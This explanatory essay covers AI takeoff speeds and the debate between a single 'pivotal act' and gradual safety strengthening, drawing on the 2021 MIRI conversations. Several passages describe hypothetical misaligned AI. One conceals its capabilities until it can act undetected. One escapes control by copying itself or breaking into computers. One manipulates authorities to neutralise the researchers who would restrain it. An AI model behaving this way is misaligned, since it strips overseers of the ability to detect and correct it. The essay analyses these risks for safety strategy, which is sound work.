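# Takeoff speed and the choice between one decisive act and gradual strengthening in AI safety

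## The danger that remains after one success, and two answers to it

In AI safety research, "takeoff" is the transition from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond them. Nobody knows how long it would last, and guesses range from hours to many years. The guess matters for a strategic disagreement about what people should do once somebody has built a very capable AI that works as intended. Some researchers want to use that first success for a single act that ends the danger from everyone else's systems. Others expect many modest improvements by many people to reduce the danger, and see no need for such an act.

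An AI system is aligned if it does what its makers intend and would keep doing so even when it could do otherwise. While a misaligned system is weak, its makers can notice that it is pursuing something else and retrain it, but once it is far more capable than they are, it may be able to stop them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the more hopeful people in this debate, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". The title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of the single decisive act. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that the danger is real but disagree about what would remove it.

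### Why one aligned system is not enough

If one developer succeeds in aligning its AI, that does not align the AI a competitor is training. Alignment depends on how developers train a system and what safeguards they put around it. The competitor may not know the method, may find it too slow or too expensive, or may not believe in the danger.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, states the danger as a premise in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). If the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably eventually build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. Critch accepts this premise, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects continue, because he does not think stopping them is the first group's job.

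Caution by one developer does not help much either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a company that drops out of the race leaves the remaining companies as dangerous as before. A company that stays ahead can use its lead for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts, which may be very little time when everyone is racing.

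The premise can be disputed. One reader of Critch's essay asked why the leading project could not protect people while the others carried on. The reader suggested that it could supply vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked, broker agreements between rivals, and use its head start to grow faster than they did. The reader later withdrew the comment. The same discussion raised a problem for any such plan. Safety work takes time, so a careful leader may lose its lead. How well one good system can protect the world also depends on how much easier attack is than defence, which nobody in the discussion could settle.

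### The decisive act

A decisive act is a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that lastingly prevents others from causing an AI catastrophe. The term in the literature is "pivotal act", and its standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory. Yudkowsky originally defined it there as any event that will make a large difference a billion years later, including catastrophes. By late 2021, researchers were using the term only for good events, meaning those that secure a win or make one much more likely. That November, an editor changed the entry to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement. It now defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which is still broader than preventing an AI catastrophe.

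Yudkowsky discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, in September 2021. In the best case, he said in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to the point of disaster. Before that period ended, one of them would have to use its AGI to prevent actors who developed AGI later from destroying the world.

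Yudkowsky's stock illustration is to melt all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run large AI systems. Without them, nobody could build a rival. An AGI would design self-replicating, molecule-scale machines that spread through the open air and destroy only these chips. He offered this only as a stand-in, and thought it a poor choice in practice because the machines would have to handle all the complicated details of the open world correctly. The act he actually had in mind would be easier to align an AGI to perform, but he did not name it because it too lay far outside what is politically acceptable. The illustration still gives a sense of how much power such an act would take and how alarming it would sound.

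Most good things that an AI might do fall well short of the definition. Arbital's list of events that do not qualify includes curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Other AI projects would still be running after any of these. The definition is also meant to exclude an AI sealed off so tightly that it can only confirm whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs. Such an AI might well be safe, and somebody could argue that it helps to save the world because it might speed up mathematics, which is useful to alignment research. But mathematical progress has many sources, so adding one more changes the odds very little and does nothing to stop the second developer.

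Arbital illustrates the distinction with a card game. A dealer draws from a deck containing a few aces, which represent superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that changed the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The exact line between the two is unclear, and the entry includes a category of borderline cases.

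People have used the term more loosely than this. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI released the 2021 conversations, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the decisive act might be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to do this would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that both are more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. He thought that if you could trust an AI that far, you should already have used a less trusted one for some other act. Ngo called this a crux, meaning a point on which his wider view depended. It also matters for most gradual plans, which centre on AI help with alignment research.

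A decisive act differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority for an actor, human or AI, to take control of the world if it tried. An actor may have this advantage and never use it. Christiano describes it as overwhelming hard power and observes that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would need it. An organisation that could destroy every AI chip on Earth against their owners' will could impose much else, and governments would notice. But some candidate acts, such as raising human intelligence, do not obviously require such power.

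### Gradual strengthening

The other answer, gradual strengthening, is for many actors to lower the danger through many modest steps, none of which has to be decisive. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, describes such a programme in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He wants to use AI labour, as it becomes available, to improve the ability to develop new AI capabilities safely, judge how risky the next step is, and hold back when necessary.

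Ordinary computer security is one example. A misaligned AI trying to escape its developer's control would probably have to copy itself to other machines or break into other people's computers. Both would become much harder if AI systems could check enough of the world's code and prove it secure. No single fix would be enough to keep people safe, but each would remove one way to escape, no matter which company built the AI.

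Better alignment methods are another. Developers already use AI to grade the outputs of models in training, to label the parts of a neural network by what they respond to, and to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating on its task. Carlsmith expects later systems to take over more of the research, from proposing ideas to running experiments. The inventors of a method that works can also pass it on to the second developer, who might otherwise have gone without it.

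Rules could also slow reckless projects. Regulators ask the builders of nuclear plants and airliners for a detailed case that the product is safe. Carlsmith would ask at least as much of an AI company whose product might kill everyone, and would not let it proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. He thinks domestic regulation is more likely than international agreement, but he is fairly pessimistic about both, and domestic rules would do nothing to slow a less careful project abroad.

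Christiano would add AI systems that convincingly demonstrate the danger to people who doubt it, and honest AI systems that compete in the economy and so leave less money and influence for a dishonest one to take. Any one of these measures can fail without the whole effort failing. Carlsmith calls the combined result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

### Where the two answers meet

A decisive act or a gradual programme can be peaceful or violent, and the work of one organisation or many. One of Arbital's examples of a decisive act is peaceful. An AI works out how to scan human brains and run them as software, and its operators use it to copy fifty researchers, presumably willing ones, and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each researcher would then have about 27 years to work on alignment in a single day. This damages nobody's property, and although the researchers might still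 fail, they would no longer be racing equally fast competitors. The borderline cases include a highly collective one, a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices stands ready to disable, with an electromagnetic pulse, any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it, even though the resulting equipment would be the same. A gradual programme may therefore include very large steps, provided that no single actor has to carry out the whole change.

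Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the essay, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal sounds milder than it is. His objection to the example is fair, because sharing out the construction of the devices does not remove the coercion if some government refuses to have them on its soil. The objection is weaker against the distinction the example illustrates, and Critch had already said he was assuming for the sake of argument that the system would work.

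Not all defenders of decisive acts insist on a lone actor. One of them, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Critch's essay, wanted people to search for both less destructive acts and processes, and to choose a process if it turned out most likely to succeed. The commenter objected to ruling out acts before the search had begun. As Carlsmith understood them in 2025, MIRI's leaders thought that researchers with enhanced intelligence would have to solve alignment, and that until they could, the world would probably need something like a sustained global pause, which would require many governments.

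The two schools still disagree about how much depends on a single success. The first holds that smaller improvements only delay the disaster unless someone carries out a sufficiently powerful act, while the second holds that enough smaller improvements would prevent the disaster on their own.

### The 2021 conversations

The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky opened a series of chatroom debates arranged by MIRI, and later writing on the subject constantly refers to them. The debates ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021, according to MIRI's index. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations* from November 2021 into early 2022. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated the first debate. Christiano joined for the arguments over the pace of AI progress, as did Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had forecast the arrival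 of advanced AI by comparing computers with brains. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, joined the final debate, on why alignment might fail to carry over to new situations when capabilities do. Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Beth Barnes also contributed. Critch and Carlsmith are not listed as participants, and their essays came later.

The order of topics suggests that decisive acts and takeoff speed are connected. The opening debate, on 5 to 12 September, was largely about decisive acts and whether anyone could align an AI strong enough to perform one. By 14 September Yudkowsky was criticising an essay by Christiano on takeoff speeds, and the two were soon arguing about it directly. Yet neither definition mentions speed. A decisive act would still be decisive, and a safety rule or a security repair would still be a modest step, whether AI took a week or a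 decade to pass from human level to far beyond it. The definitions therefore don't explain why the length of takeoff should affect the choice between decisive acts and modest steps.

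## What "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean

People use "fast takeoff" to mean at least three things: that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, that it gets there in a jump, or that it has little effect on the economy until very late. A takeoff could have any one of these features without the others, so two people who both expect a fast takeoff can have quite different futures in mind.

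AI forecasting in general has the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, argues that much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from forecasters predicting different things. Some take AGI's arrival to mean that AI can do the work, some that organisations have put it to use, and some that it has transformed society. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

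### Time on the clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose duration because it affects what kinds of response are feasible.

Later writers have come to use "slow" for much shorter periods, because hardly anyone in the current debate defends a takeoff of centuries. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as one that lasts months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

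For strategy, it makes sense to define takeoff speeds by what people could do in the time available. A fast takeoff lasts hours to weeks, which is too short for institutions to respond. A slow takeoff lasts several years or more, and AI has large effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist. An intermediate takeoff lasts from a few months to about three years.

Any figure for the duration of takeoff also depends on the start and end points chosen. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, mostly measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks that people do for pay to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably rearrange their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a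 priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace all the people who do these tasks.

Davidson admits that such starting and stopping points are fairly arbitrary. Someone who measures from 20% automation will report a longer takeoff than someone who measures from when AI matches human researchers, even if both expect the same events.

### Doubling times of the world economy

In 2018, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by its effect on the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

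"Slow" is misleading, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. In the historical series that the *Takeoff speeds report* uses, the fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1977. Even a takeoff that Christiano would call slow therefore includes growth almost four times as fast as any in that series, followed by a year in which output doubles again. CeSIA cites his comparison of slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that happens 10 to 100 times faster.

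The test depends on the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If the economy doubles in 16 years, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and people get some experience of each new pace. They get no such experience if it goes from a 20-year doubling straight to a one-year doubling. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. He finds ratios between 2 and 3 for the period from 1100 to 1913, when the world industrialised.

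In research for the group AI Impacts, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one possible case, around the beginning of agriculture in about 9000 BC, for which the records are sparse. By the ratio test this may have been a fast takeoff, although it lasted thousands of years and probably nobody alive at the time noticed it. The ratio measures how abruptly growth changes relative to earlier growth, so you also need the actual number of years to know how long people would have to respond.

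Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come at a later date. Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. His claim can also hold for calendar dates if the amount of training AGI requires is held fixed. As Davidson points out, a faster takeoff then means a longer wait for AGI, because earlier systems will have done less to speed up the research. But people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the training requirements too.

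### A world that ends before the economy grows

Yudkowsky's more serious complaint about the test was that Christiano had misdescribed his view. Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody died within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth.

His reason was that regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back more than a shortage of ideas does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. A company about to build a world-ending AI might use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

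Christiano's test does not fit this picture well. Yudkowsky was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of world output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a one-year doubling. If it does not count, the one-year doubling may never happen, and the test can't be used to classify the takeoff as fast or slow.

Christiano thought that some countries might refuse to build the new things AI made possible, but that the whole world probably would not. He suggested a bet on whether global output would grow by 10% in a single year before the world ended. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, although his own did not rule it out. Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until everyone was dead. He predicted ordinary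 economic growth up to that point, but we would also see ordinary growth if powerful AI were a long way off.

Davidson avoids some of this confusion by separating the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. Capabilities could rise quickly while regulation and caution delay their use for decades. Impact could also be more sudden than the growth in capabilities. In his extreme example, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic impact until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes control by force. That is very close to Yudkowsky's picture, but it could happen even if the AI's capabilities had been growing for years, so a flat economy is not evidence that capabilities will jump.

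### The case against GDP

Output can also grow little when AI's abilities increase greatly. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same, because cognitive labour alone can't produce physical goods such as houses. He still reports GDP, since it tends to rise with military power and technological progress, but he emphasizes what AI can do more and warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities.

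Kokotajlo goes further and argues that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He focuses instead on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could come years before or after growth accelerates, because the abilities that threaten human control differ from those that raise output, and they take different amounts of time to have an effect.

An AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking would be far too expensive to replace most workers, but a single copy might be good enough at politics to neutralise the people who want to restrain it. Those people may be a small group of researchers whom the authorities already find tiresome, so the AI would only have to help persuade the authorities that the existing safeguards worked. Its cost might then fall slowly, and the economy might double over four years before it doubled in one. This takeoff would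 be slow by Christiano's test, even though people lost control near the start.

Kokotajlo also describes the opposite error. Suppose new products take several years to spread through the economy, while weaker AI systems are already earning money, causing accidents and frightening the public. Research then accelerates before most of the products reach the market, and growth goes from 3% to 300% with little time spent around 30%. This would count as fast under the test, even though everyone had years of warning.

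Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but in his view world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, for instance, had grown by 0.39% a year since 1500, against 0.14% a year in the five centuries before. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. His general argument doesn't depend on it, since he assumes only that taking power can require less time or fewer resources than transforming an economy.

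Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return instead of by GDP. He would call takeoff slower if there were smaller failures to learn from, if people were widely alarmed, if AI systems were varied and spread across many projects, and if the world had already become strange. These conditions are worth knowing, but they make a poor definition of speed for anyone who wants to reason from speed to strategy. If "slow" means that people get plenty of warning, then a slow takeoff gives them warning by definition, and we learn nothing about whether extra time would produce it.

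### Continuous progress that ends abruptly

Progress is continuous if each system is preceded by one almost as capable. CeSIA treat continuity as separate from speed and describe it as a matter of surprise. Continuous progress follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, while discontinuous progress breaks it. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference between continuity and speed with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but is still too steep to ski down safely.

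Yudkowsky accepts continuity in this weak sense. He says an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its programmers will come before one that can hide them completely, though perhaps only two hours before. Christiano expects a stronger kind of continuity, which differs mainly in the length of the gap. He expects that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, one that existed years earlier could have done it in a month.

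In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano mentions a series that shows how a continuous process can still end suddenly. If AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research in 12 months, the faster field needs only 6 months to double its speed again, then 3 months, and so on. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also applies the term to the early stages, when humans still do almost all of the work.

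| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Months left until month 24 | Speed of research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 times |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 4 times |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 0.75 | 32 times |

As doublings are added, the total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ..., approaches 24 months. After *n* doublings, 24/2ⁿ months remain, which is about three weeks after five doublings and about 17 hours after ten. The speed of research rises continuously, without any jumps. But someone who had watched it double over the first year might expect the next doubling to take another year, when it would take only six months.

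Real research cannot double its speed infinitely many times. Experiments take time and factories can make only so many chips, so the series must break down at some point. The arithmetic also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research, so that a field working twice as fast finishes the next one in half the time. In Bostrom's more general formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort applied) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

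If every doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so each doubling takes 12 months and there is no abrupt end. If every doubling takes one and a half times as much research, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, for a total of 48 months, with more than 11 of those months left after the fifth doubling. A fairly small difference in how quickly research gets harder can therefore extend the time left after the fifth doubling from three weeks to most of a year.

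The shape of the growth curve does not determine how long a takeoff lasts. CeSIA associates a fast takeoff with growth whose rate keeps rising, and a slow one with linear or exponential growth. But a series in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before would last 24 days if the first doubling took 12 days, and 24 years if it took 12 years.

### Crossing a threshold

Yudkowsky uses nuclear physics to show why a small improvement may have a very large effect. In a nuclear pile, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is multiplied by *kⁿ*.

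A pile with a factor of 0.999 and one with a factor of 1.001 look similar after 100 generations, when the first has lost about 10% of its neutrons and the second has gained about 10%. After 10,000 generations, the first is down to about one 22,000th of its original level and has practically died out, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold and is still growing. Raising the factor by only 0.2% turns a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself.

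Yudkowsky raised this point against Christiano's argument that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Even if that is true, a mediocre AI's improvements might peter out, while a slightly better AI's improvements keep leading to more. Gradual changes in the AI's design would then produce an abrupt change in its results.

The first pile to go critical also shows that crossing a threshold need not be fast. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Cascades Cycles Insight* recounts how Enrico Fermi ran it in Chicago at a factor of 1.0006. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it continue for 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000-fold. The reaction had changed in kind, but the people in the room had plenty of time to stop it.

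They might not have had that time if the factor had been higher. At 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,160 generations, and at 1.02 it takes 35. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an unknown effect pushing the factor to 1.02 as the intensity rose, faster than anyone could throw in the emergency cadmium to absorb the neutrons. Fermi knew the physics well enough to stay close to the threshold, and he kept the power low. It is much less clear that the builders of a self-improving AI would know where their threshold was.

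The analogy is also imperfect because the uranium and the arrangement of the pile largely set the factor by which neutrons multiply, whereas a self-improving AI would change its own ability to make further improvements. This could make the process more explosive than a pile, or less so if the easy improvements ran out. The example shows that smooth inputs can have abrupt results, but physics cannot establish whether AI has such a threshold.

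### The time that matters

Fast and slow takeoff differ most in how much time people would have with AI systems that they can still correct, but that are capable enough to help with safety work or reveal something about the dangerous ones.

| Case | Example | What people see beforehand | Time with capable but correctable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous and slow | World output doubles in eight years, then four, then two | Large economic effects and a series of gradually stronger systems | Probably years |
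| Continuous and fast | The halving series with a first doubling of 12 days | A clear trend, but little time to act on it | Days or weeks |
| Discontinuous after a long calm | A new design crosses a threshold and then improves itself rapidly | Ordinary growth and useful but limited AI | Possibly none |

This feature is the one that matters for strategy, and the total length of AI's development is a poor guide to whether it will be present. Selling translation software for ten years would give developers little practice with an AI that might escape. *Takeoff speeds report* makes a similar point about alignment research, which is likely to be most useful on systems that resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behaviour but are not yet dangerous.

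In the 24-month series, the answer depends on when AI becomes capable enough to learn from. If that happens at the first doubling, people have at most 12 months with such systems, and less if they lose the ability to correct the systems before the series ends. If it happens at the fifth, they have three weeks. AI might also speed up safety research in that time, but a parliament would have no longer to act.

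## The 2021 argument over sudden or gradual progress

People will have time to work with capable but correctable AI only if such systems exist for a while before dangerous ones do. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that they will. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and rejected most of it, and the two argued about it over the following weeks, sometimes joined by Cotra, Shulman and others. Both expected AI to improve itself explosively at some point, which they called "foom", but they disagreed about what would exist in the years before that.

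### Christiano's argument

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That one would be almost as useful, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so somebody will pay to build it about as soon as it is possible.

The essay, parts of which Yudkowsky and Christiano quote in their exchange, also makes an economic argument. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could only transform the world, since they would then have had six months of enormous profits. Similarly, if an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a cheaper one would already have given someone a large military advantage, which they could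 have used to take the later project's resources.

This is why Christiano expects a month-long explosion years before any system could foom in a day. By the same reasoning, a still weaker system should have started a slower explosion before the month-long one. Repeating the argument leads to the conclusion that AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Christiano asks why AI would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, if it could have overtaken them when doubling took a year.

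A small calculation illustrates Christiano's view. Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution doubles annually, from an eighth of a unit to a quarter, a half, one, two and four. Total progress then goes from 1.125 units to 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, growing by 11% in the first step and 67% in the last. Christiano accepts that the pace changes noticeably around the point where AI matches the humans, but in this example the change takes years. He roughly estimated that AI at that point would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful.

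All of this depends on the slightly worse AI arriving well before the better one, being worth having, and attracting the money. Yudkowsky disputed all three assumptions.

### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky grants that there will be a predecessor, but he thinks we can learn almost nothing from this. About an hour before the first critical nuclear pile, there was one that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He guarantees that after any fast takeoff, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed towards the last one.

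He mainly disputed the claim that the slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. He argued that a precursor may contain 19 of the 20 essential ideas and still have much less than 95% of the ability, and an even smaller share of the effect on the world. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to the AI technology of its day, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

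His most important example is humans and chimpanzees. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology, but they have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world and have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains also let us build nuclear plants.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select for usefulness. A process can progress smoothly on the measure it selects for and erratically on everything else. Chimpanzees are poor at science because evolution never selected them for it, so they don't show that a nearly human mind must be nearly useless. AI developers will select for usefulness. If general intelligence is very useful, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to have it early, so the first general systems will be weak.

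Yudkowsky thought this explained away the only relevant case. He argued that natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce ability across a huge range of new tasks, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI researchers could come across a change like that too. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, found reasons to set aside each counterexample, and then returned to the default without arguing for it.

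The human case shows that such a change is possible, but not that engineers will reach it before they have built a long series of weaker general systems, because engineers search differently than evolution did and get paid for partial success. Yudkowsky himself remarked that AI training had already produced something no animal has, a shallow generality that comes from absorbing patterns across enormous amounts of data. This suggests that AI need not repeat the path from chimpanzee to human, though it doesn't show which path AI will take instead.

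Shulman doubted that the human case involved a sudden innovation. In a later conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said the history of human brains gives no strong evidence of a fundamental change in "software", as opposed to larger brains and gradually increasing selection for thought, communication and culture. He also pointed out that AI had been passing human competence in many fields over decades, while running on far less computing power than a human brain. This progress looked smoother to him than the arrival of modern humans.

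### Two readings of the Wright Flyer

The clearest statement of the disagreement came in the same conversation, in an argument about the first powered flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903. Yudkowsky saw the flight as simply something that happened one day, when a machine flew after earlier ones had failed. He thought anyone could fit it into a grand story about travel and industry afterwards, but doubted that people who knew the story up to that point could have used it to predict the Wright Flyer.

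Cotra, explaining Christiano's view, replied that the first flight made no immediate difference to travel, and that aircraft did so only decades later, after heavy investment. Christiano expects smooth progress on things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The flight at Kitty Hawk brought a jump in how high people could fly, which almost nobody was working on, but no jump in the cost of travel.

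So the two sides place present-day AI at different points in the analogy. Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of AGI will be Kitty Hawk, and that all AI so far belongs to the earlier history of travel. Christiano thinks Kitty Hawk has already happened, with something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that turned the field towards deep learning in 2012, and that we are now living through the decades of improvement that follow. The analogy fits both accounts equally well, so it can't be used to decide between them. The answer depends on whether today's systems are weak versions of the dangerous kind, or a different kind of thing made from the same materials. Cotra suggested that if the human brain was mostly a bigger chimpanzee brain, AGI might come from steadily improving existing methods. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer didn't need a new kind of steel to be the first machine to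 fly.

Christiano's side also appealed to the history of technology. AI Impacts had collected cases of technological progress, including the sizes of ships and the lengths of bridges, and sudden large jumps were rare. Rob Bensinger could not see why this mattered. In his view, whether some undiscovered algorithm can do science at a human level without vast computing power is a fact about computation that has no effect on the length of bridges.

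Shulman answered that the record is evidence about invention, including in computer science. When thousands or millions of people contribute ideas, single insights seldom produce enormous leaps, so expecting such a leap just as AI starts to accelerate its own development means assuming an additional miracle. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden breakthrough in design, but not a sudden ending. As the halving series showed, feedback can produce a sudden ending without any rare insight, and Shulman did expect feedback to accelerate progress wildly.

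### Concealment and regulation

Yudkowsky argues that even if AI's abilities rise smoothly, its surroundings contain thresholds. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean does nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught by its operators. A slightly better AI that is certain it can hide everything acts at once. The operators therefore see good behaviour turn into a catastrophe after only a small increase in ability.

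The operators may hold back too. Suppose their AI can design molecular machines, but not ones good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A demonstration would bring unwelcome attention without saving the world, so they say nothing and keep working. The next version then looks like a sudden advance to outsiders.

In these examples, Christiano's weaker system still exists but is much less valuable. He expects early systems to have visible effects that let people prepare, but an AI or a company with reasons to hide what it can do would produce fewer of these effects. How well an AI could hide its abilities depends on whether it can plan around its operators before they learn to detect such planning.

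Regulation is the other threshold. Yudkowsky thinks the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get past the rules altogether. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early electronic currency that ran into legal trouble, would have done nobody any good, but Bitcoin held off regulators long enough to become enormous. On this view, AI might earn little until it could do something equally drastic.

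Christiano saw plenty of room for improvement in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data centre. He also argued that if a world-ending system could appear unexpectedly, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. By the end of the evening he understood that Yudkowsky didn't predict this because an unexpected prototype would need a permit to make money, but not to end the world. That makes Yudkowsky's position consistent, but it also means that the absence of such products can't count against it.

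### Who pays for the precursor

Christiano's argument also depends on investors finding the right line of research. Yudkowsky thinks they often miss it. Very little of the money people spent on travelling machines went to the Wright brothers. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was trying to build a similar system. Yudkowsky compared Christiano's world to one in which vaccine factories were ready on the first day of the Covid-19 pandemic because investors had worked out in advance how profitable they would be.

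Christiano explained AlphaGo differently. Little money had been spent on computer Go, and an individual programmer could set the state of the art until a large laboratory entered the field. He would expect a jump in those conditions, and thought this one amounted to a few years of ordinary progress. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI was close to transforming the world, and thought no newcomer could surprise an industry of that size in the same way. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

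A new result in early November became a practical test of this. EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, because it was a large leap in what he regarded as the most AGI-like part of the field. One outside estimate was that the most efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well.

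When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it, Christiano guessed that this measure had improved fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold in successive years, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking. Hardly anyone had been working on the problem. A small academic group held the previous record, and he thought that combining two existing methods would have beaten it by a good margin.

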